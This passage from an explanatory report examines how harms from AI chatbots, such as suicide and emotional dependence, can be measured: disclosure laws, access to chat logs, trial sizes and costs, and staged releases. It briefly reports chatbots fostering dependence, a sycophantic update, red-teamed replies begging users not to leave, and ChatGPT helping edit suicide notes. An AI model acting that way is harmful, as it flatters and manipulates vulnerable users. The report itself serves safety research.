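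SB 243 is the only one of the five that requires companies to report a statistic about users regularly. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must report how many times in the previous year they referred a user to a crisis service. A service can report fewer referrals, and so look safer, because it detects fewer of its suicidal users. If two services each have 100,000 conversations a year with suicidal users, one that detects 90% of them would report 90,000 referrals, and one that detects 30% would report 30,000. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which should help, but legislators dropped an earlier draft's requirement for regular outside audits. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue, and a lawsuit could reveal records that the annual report leaves out.

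The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information without passing a new rule. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. These orders can cover studies of harm that the companies never published. But this was a single inquiry, and it gave outside researchers no right to see the answers.

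### The argument over chat logs

In an interview published by *Vanity Fair* on 5 October 2026, the magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Sophie Rottenberg's death. Guiducci asked whether OpenAI would use the conversations of people in crisis to improve its mental health protocols, according to Infobae's *OpenAI interrumpe entrevista a Sam Altman* (2026). Altman said the company relied on experts, who weren't sure what to do either. His first answer on releasing such conversations to researchers was "probably not without their consent", but he then took back the "probably", as quoted in TMZ's *Sam Altman Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026).

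Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, replied in the same magazine four days later. Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother* reports that she wrote that researchers had been asking for user data "loud and clear" and called the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that relies on personal information. TMZ's *Sam Altman Ripped By Suicide Victim's Mother* (2026) reports that she would gladly give researchers her daughter's log if it helped them learn what moves someone from vague suicidal thoughts to carrying out a plan.

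Reiley has a copy of the log and has already shared it with NPR, so she doesn't need OpenAI's help to donate it. But researchers can't answer her question from one log. They would need a case-control study comparing chats from many people who died with chats from many who had similar thoughts and lived. OpenAI may hold both sets of chats, but it often won't know which users died, because people also stop using their accounts when they switch to another chatbot. Someone would need names to match accounts with death records. If OpenAI removed every identifying detail before releasing the chats, it would protect its users but make this study impossible. Medical researchers often solve this problem by having a trusted body link the records and remove the names before anyone analyses them. This could work for chats too, if OpenAI cooperated and the law allowed it.

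Consent is hardest to obtain in the cases that matter most here. A person who has died can't give it, and relatives aren't an obvious substitute. Sophie had hidden her distress from her parents, and other people may tell a chatbot things because their families won't find out. A setting could let users choose in advance whether researchers may study their chats after they die, much as some countries ask people about organ donation. This would meet Altman's condition. Those who agreed would still differ from those who refused, but they would have decided before the crisis, so shame or anger about it couldn't affect their choice.

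People can still be identified from chat records after their names are removed. A nurse who mentions her small town, her divorce and her sister's rare illness has identified herself to anyone who knows her. She has also shared information about her sister and former husband without their agreement. If users expect outsiders to read their chats, they may stop confiding in chatbots, a possibility Quartz raises about chats that end up in court. Some people would then lose help they had found useful, and the records would no longer contain what researchers wanted to study.

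People already read some users' chats, which weakens OpenAI's position. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed a programme in which reviewers judge the quality of ChatGPT's answers to real prompts, some of which contain sensitive personal information. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to do this, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. They don't see usernames, but they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and OpenAI admits that its filters can miss personal details. The setting that allows this is on by default for consumers and off by default for business and educational customers. One reviewer doubted that most users knew this was happening.

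Some people already read the chats, so the dispute is about who may read them and for what purpose. OpenAI can reply that users have had the chance to switch off the use of their chats for improving its products, but have never had a choice about academic research. That distinction is fair, though a default that few people notice is weak consent to either use. The leak supports both sides because it showed that strangers were reading private conversations and also put real prompts in front of a journalist, which can happen when more people have access.

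Researchers can sometimes study chats without reading them. A company can run an outside team's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals, as Anthropic does with Clio, though Clio's privacy protections are not formally guaranteed. Totals may be enough to show how often something happens. Researchers who want to know how a 1,800-page conversation went wrong will probably have to read it, perhaps in a secure facility where they can't take any text out.

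### A coalition of researchers and campaigners

Two weeks after the *Vanity Fair* interview appeared, psychologists and civil society leaders met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Chatterjee (2026) reports in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that lawyers and parents also attended.

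SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists seven areas of harm from AI use that the participants agreed urgently need research. They are mental illness, including crises and deaths; thinking and learning; relationships; emotion and identity; dependence; how people come to know things; and the development of children and adolescents. The coalition also plans shared research infrastructure, a literature review that its members will keep updating, and joint work on funding. Policy, legal and public health organisations promised to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing.

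Shared infrastructure could make donated chats much more useful. Each team recruits its own donors and writes its own definitions, so the results are hard to pool. A common collection could include people who came to no harm, providing the comparison group that the study of 19 harmed users lacked. It would still contain only chats that people agreed to donate, and it wouldn't require companies to open their records.

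The coalition's founders include campaigning groups such as Fairplay for Kids, and its literature review is described as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". Because companies have an interest in finding little harm and campaigners in finding a lot, registering each study's plan in advance and letting critics reanalyse the data would help limit bias from either group.

Children are the hardest group to study by any of these routes. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped found the coalition, surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. More than half used chatbots, and some did so for reasons "they would not share with their parents and teachers", he told NPR. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to collect a child's chats, so children who want to hide their chats from their parents have good reason not to ask for it.

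## What each method can detect and what it costs

A method that is good at finding rare crises may be useless for finding a slight rise in loneliness. The table compares the main methods and, for trials and surveys, gives the smallest effect that a study of the stated size would detect 80% of the time.

| Method | Smallest or rarest harm it can detect | Does it show cause? | Delay until results | Main expense | Who can run it |
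|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability test | Harmful answers as rare as 1 in 10,000, with special sampling | Only of the model's output | Hours to days | Building the test | Anyone with access to the model, though only the developer may have a version without safety filters |
| Expert red teaming | One failure, with no rate | Only of the model's output | Days to weeks | Experts' time | Developers and the experts they invite |
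| Uplift trial | With 153 people, a rise in success from 7% to about 22% | Yes | A year or more, including planning | Staff and laboratory | Specialist teams |
| Experiment over weeks | With 625 people, about 0.22 SD | Yes, for the versions or habits compared | Six months or more | Staff and payments to participants | Universities and other outside teams |
| Platform field experiment | With a million people, about 0.006 SD | Yes, for one change to the product | Days for clicks, months for wellbeing | Getting users to answer surveys | The operator, or outsiders with a browser extension |
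| Usage telemetry | About 1 in 1,000 conversations, if false alarms are rarer still | No | Days after release | Privacy, and checking the classifier | The operator |
| Surveys and donated chats | With 20,000 people, about 0.1 SD | No | Months | Recruiting participants | Outside researchers |
| Clinical records and incident reports | A single case | Rarely | Until somebody notices and reports it | Expert reading, and privacy | Hospitals, support groups, journalists |
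| Natural experiments and population statistics | A change of a few per cent across a forum or labour market | Sometimes, with a sound comparison group | Months to years | Waiting | Anyone with the statistics |

Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to laboratory results, incident reports to medical case reports, and long studies at many sites to epidemic surveillance. In medicine, a doctor's report of an odd reaction to a drug can prompt others to search patient records, and a pattern in those records can justify a trial. The comparison suggests that work on AI harms could follow the same order, but different organisations usually hold the cases, the records and the means to run a trial.

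### The price of a small effect

Suppose a trial compares two groups of *n* people each. Chance makes the difference between their averages vary by about √(2/*n*) SD, which is its standard error. At the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. An effect of *d* SD therefore requires

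*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*² people in each group.

An experiment needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (SD), and halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Detecting 0.1 SD, about the size of the fall in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks, takes 1,570 per group. Detecting 0.06 SD, the emotional benefit of leaving Facebook, takes 4,360.

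In the AI deactivation trial, Zhao and colleagues paid participants $22.25 for completing all the surveys, plus $80 for giving up AI for 14 days or $5.71 for one day. Payments would have totaled about $40,000 if all 625 participants had earned the full amount, but the actual total was lower because some dropped out or used AI anyway. At the same rates, payments would total at most about $204,000 for a trial with 3,140 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and about $568,000 for one with 8,720 people, enough to detect 0.06 SD.

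Surveying people before the trial lowers these numbers, because researchers can then allow for how lonely each person already was. If scores before and after the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half (a factor of 1 − 0.7²), and the $204,000 falls to about $104,000. Dropout raises the required sample again. Staff, software and recruitment cost extra, and recruitment could be the harder part. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants, so at the same rate a trial of 3,140 would require screening about 40,000.

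Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to meet a more cautious and more expensive standard, a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. This raises the 15.7 in the formula to 26, so detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take 2,600 people per group and up to $338,000 in payments. They also ask researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect falls within limits set in advance, instead of treating that result as proof of safety.

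Payments on this scale are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. But detecting a doubling of a harm as rare as 1 in 10,000 would require 235,000 people per group. At the deactivation trial's rates, that would cost about $31 million, unless the operator used people already on its platform.

### What capability tests and laboratory trials cost

Running an automated test is cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that, at April 2025 prices, running *Cybench*, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, cost $197.14 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek's R1. By the same estimates, the hardest level of GAIA, which tests general assistants, cost $1,265.02 on GPT-4.5 and $9.37 on R1. These figures cover only computation for a single run. A developer that repeats the test with different tools and prompts to find the model's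 best performance will pay many times more.

Building a test costs much more than running it. An organiser of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create. The organiser also gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. This matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 for biology benchmarks from the funder Open Philanthropy to FutureHouse, a non-profit.

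The novice trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so an uplift trial can cost less than a benchmark. A benchmark can be run again on each new model, but models now often beat one within months, after which a high score no longer reassures anybody. The trial's organiser considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year and spent much of that time piloting laboratory tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. Hong and colleagues point out that earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. A second trial should be easier now that the team knows how to run one, and most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants one more model to use adds little to the total. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit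 and there is no established procedure to check their work against.

Public budgets for red teaming often include other work. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, for technical help with enforcing the law, covers red teaming and uplift studies along with workshops, new tests and regular briefings. The whole contract is worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyberattacks, and €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and for "sociotechnical" risks such as discrimination and harm to health. Red teaming in each area must therefore cost less than that area's total, but the post doesn't show how much less.

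### Privacy, risk to participants and delay

The cheapest methods tend to intrude most on privacy. Clio could sort 100,000 conversations for about $49, but the users had not volunteered for a study. A survey of 20,000 people costs far more per person, though respondents can skip questions.

Experiments can also expose participants to harm. If researchers suspect that a flattering chatbot damages friendships, they can get randomised evidence only by giving it to some people. Schwartz and Waters plan to use safe stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks, but it is hard to think of one for dependence, because a person pretending to need a chatbot can stop at any time. A deactivation trial avoids assigning anyone to a suspect product, but it may take away something that was helping a person cope, so researchers need a way to restore access quickly.

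The largest cost may be delay. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a new version were worth ten cents a week more to each of them than the old one, every week of waiting would cost users $90 million in lost benefit, more than forty times the price of the novice trial. But if the new version seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, releasing it to everyone would seriously harm 90,000 people. Waiting can also harm users, because they keep using the old version in the meantime, and it may flatter them more than the new one would.

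### Emotional dependence, method by method

Suppose a developer makes its chatbot warmer, and some users come to rely on it so heavily for comfort that they struggle to cope without it. Researchers could look for this dependence with every method in the table, but they would get very different results.

An automated test would have scripted users describe a lonely evening and count the replies that encourage them to rely on the chatbot, which might be 2%. A filter for forbidden words would probably find nothing, since "I'm always here for you" contains none. Scripted users also can't become dependent. Schwartz and Waters point out that over-reliance builds up over thousands of ordinary exchanges, which a fixed script leaves out. Red teamers might get the chatbot to declare its love and beg a user not to leave. That would prove the chatbot can produce such replies, but Vaccaro and colleagues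 note that these exercises usually end once the harmful words appear, before anyone learns how they affect a person.

Uplift trials don't obviously apply to dependence, because it isn't a task that an attacker is trying to complete, but they could be adapted. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. A study of dependence would need to add a group of people who have used the AI for months and then have to manage without it. If they coped worse than people who had never had it, that would be good evidence of dependence.

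In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking chatbot led about one extra person in 23 to miss it more while liking it less, a possible sign of dependence. A deactivation trial might not detect dependent users at all. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,895 of the people they screened were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relied on a chatbot to get through the night would be among the least likely to agree. If a few such people did join and felt terrible, the average could still improve and hide their distress.

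The developer's A/B test would probably show longer conversations and more return visits. Both would look like success unless the company had also asked users how they were coping. Its usage data might resemble OpenAI's, in which 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. If that rate still held at 900 million weekly users, it would amount to 1.35 million people. But the data can't show how many of them had nobody else to talk to and were better off with the chatbot.

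A survey might find that people who use the chatbot for company are more depressed, without showing which came first. A psychiatric clinic might record a handful of patients who mentioned the chatbot. If the developer later withdrew the warm version, angry posts would show that many users had cared about it, which fits both dependence and real benefit. National loneliness figures would almost certainly not show the effect of this one product.

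The developer could have a test result of 2%, a trial result of one in 23 (4.3%) and a telemetry result of 0.15%, and all three could be correct, because the methods define dependence differently and count different things. The test counts replies, the trial counts people given a particular chatbot, and telemetry counts users who typed something that revealed their attachment. People rarely say that they miss a chatbot more than they enjoy it, so a questionnaire will find cases that transcripts don't.

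### When users and classifiers disagree

Some results conflict more directly. For example, a chatbot might assure a woman who talks to it every night during her divorce that she can always turn to it. She might give the conversation a thumbs-up, while a classifier marks it as encouraging dependence. Anthropic's usage data contained many such cases, and users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average.

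A user knows far more about her life than a classifier does, and most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when the harm is rare. But her rating of a conversation records how she felt at the time, so it can miss dependence, which concerns how she will manage months later. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people don't always recognise emotional effects while experiencing them, so evaluators can't rely only on what people report at the time. That is reasonable, but it would be dangerous to conclude that the classifier is right whenever a user disagrees, because a company could then dismiss anyone who said that a chatbot had helped.

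Asking her again later would help, as would asking whether she sees her friends as often as she used to. The operator could learn more from an experiment with 2,000 consenting users whose highly rated conversations its classifier has flagged. It would randomly give half of them a version that is just as kind but encourages them to call a friend, then survey everyone after three months. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations. If people with the new version were less lonely and no more distressed, the original replies were probably doing some harm. If there was no difference, either the flagged replies were fairly harmless or the encouragement didn't work, and the operator would need to check whether anyone had called a friend.

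This trial would leave 1,000 people with a product the company suspects of harming them. They would have had it anyway, which makes the trial easier to defend, but the company would need to watch them for signs of crisis and be ready to end the trial early.

### Should harms of use delay a release?

Companies and their critics disagree about what should follow from evidence like this. One view is that companies should reserve strict release thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, and deal with dependence or loneliness through monitoring and product rules, as OpenAI does in its 2025 framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer that starts from catastrophic outcomes "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". Specialists in biological weapons are scarce, and a safety team that has to check thirty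 thresholds may check all of them badly.

Product rules can also take effect faster than a framework. After releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI made several changes that didn't require delaying a model. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions and began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in February 2026 it was preparing a "trusted contact" feature for adults.

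Others want harms of use to have their own triggers inside safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, both of which already occur. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety engineers in other industries increasingly count some psychological harms as hazards, while some definitions used for frontier AI leave out the psychological harm that sycophancy could cause. *Affective AI Safety* argues that a company has to prevent emotional attachment from forming because reasoning with people can rarely undo it, so a pop-up after three hours of conversation may come too late.

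The positions differ less in practice than in theory. OpenAI has promised to test new models for emotional reliance and to let behavioural problems block a release. In December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness, he mentioned the effect of models on mental health alongside their growing ability to find security flaws, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025). The job description still referred to "new risks of severe harm". In its tender, the European Commission puts sociotechnical risks next to weapons and cyberattacks, and asks contractors to develop risk models and thresholds across these areas. So at least one regulator thinks such thresholds are worth attempting, though nobody has yet shown that they work.

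A practical objection to triggers for harms of use is that the model may be replaced before the study ends. Four new frontier models came out while the novice trial was running, and a study of dependence might need a year. The trial's organiser proposes in the METR post that researchers run large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. A company could do the same for dependence by studying features that carry over from one model to the next, such as warmth, memory or a persistent character. A finding that memory makes people more dependent would still be useful after the company retired the model it studied.

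The METR proposal assumes that a company can reverse a release if a later trial finds a problem. A company usually can if the model runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose parameters it has published. Dependence makes reversal harder still, because users remain attached after the product is withdrawn. Replika's users grieved when the company changed their companions overnight. A company that waits until millions of people are attached may have no harmless way to act, although people who want to leave harms of use to monitoring often argue that these harms are reversible.

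Another weakness of monitoring is that it may not oblige anyone to act on the results. Suppose the share of users with signs of dependence rises from 0.15% to 0.18% over three months, then to 0.22%. The first rise might come from new users and the second from a change to the classifier, and the team reading the figures may also have a target for the time users spend on the product. The share could then rise by almost half without anyone deciding that this is acceptable. OpenAI did withdraw its sycophantic update within days without a formal trigger, but that change was sudden and conspicuous, whereas a slow rise has no obvious point at which to act.

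Writing a trigger into a framework doesn't guarantee action either. OpenAI's first framework ruled out releasing a model with more than "medium" risk, but Fortune reported that the company changed this policy in 2025. Bengio and colleagues add that frontier AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. A badly chosen trigger could also go off too often. A company that tests 20 unrelated measures every quarter at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm per quarter if nothing has changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

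On balance, the argument for separate treatment is strong for severe misuse, because a developer has to prevent the first incident. It is a much weaker argument for having no triggers for other harms. Dependence probably doesn't need the same thresholds as biological weapons, or even the same document, but someone must be obliged to act on a particular result.

### Releasing in stages

A company could create that obligation with a staged release. It would give the new version to a random 1% of users, keep a comparison group of the same size on the old one, and decide in advance what results would lead it to expand, pause or withdraw the release. For ChatGPT, 1% is about nine million people. They would get the benefits straight away, and the company would learn about harm before exposing the other 99%.

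The company would have to choose outcomes that it doesn't already tune for, such as loneliness, time with other people and how users cope when the chatbot is unavailable. It should measure benefits too, or a useful product could fail because of one small disadvantage. Then it would set a margin, the largest worsening it would accept. Suppose the margin for loneliness was 0.05 SD. The company would expand the release if the whole 95% interval for the increase in loneliness lay below 0.05, and stop it if the whole interval lay above 0.05. Otherwise, it would keep the release at the same stage while it collected more answers.

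The earlier formula also gives the size of the survey if the margin replaces the effect. If the new version makes no difference, 6,280 answers from each group give the company an 80% chance of showing that any harm is below 0.05 SD. A margin of 0.02 SD would take 39,250 answers per group. If only 2% of the nine million people in each group replied, the company would have 180,000 answers per group, more than enough for either margin. The problem would be nonresponse bias, particularly if the new version made lonely users more willing to answer.

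No formula can determine the margin. By the earlier bell-curve reasoning, a shift of 0.05 SD would add about 2.6 million people in need of help among 900 million users. The company would have to defend that figure, or choose a smaller margin, before it knew the results.

Rare crises barely affect an average, so they need their own rule. A staged release supplies the comparison group that telemetry normally lacks. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the old version's group of nine million would contain about 6,300 such users. A 10% increase would add 630 in the new version's group, more than five times the standard error of the difference (about 115), so the company could detect it within a week. False alarms would occur in both groups and mostly cancel out when the company subtracted one count from the other, though less so if the new version's writing style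 confused the classifier.

Companies would be tempted to check the results every week and stop as soon as they saw a difference. If there is no real difference, testing the accumulating data five times at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks, and a company could do the same for loneliness. For suicides or psychosis, it might prefer to accept more false alarms, because a needless week-long pause does less harm than missing a rise.

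A four-week test on 1% of users wouldn't show what happens over a year. The company could instead release the new version to nearly everyone but keep a small random group on the old one, even after the next model arrived. Comparing that group with everyone else would show the combined effect of all the changes since the old version. This could show whether the product was getting better or worse for its users, but not which change was responsible. The company would have to keep fixing security flaws in the old version and ask people in the group whether they were willing to wait for improvements that everyone else had.

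The plan also has to cover how to stop. If users have become attached to a version that fails, removing it overnight could cause some of the distress the company was trying to prevent. The company could instead warn users, reduce the warmth gradually and offer extra support to those who used it most. The company, or preferably an outside body, should publish the rules before the first stage begins, so that others can check whether the company followed them.

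Staged release cannot replace thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, because giving a dangerous model to nine million randomly chosen people first would offer very little protection.
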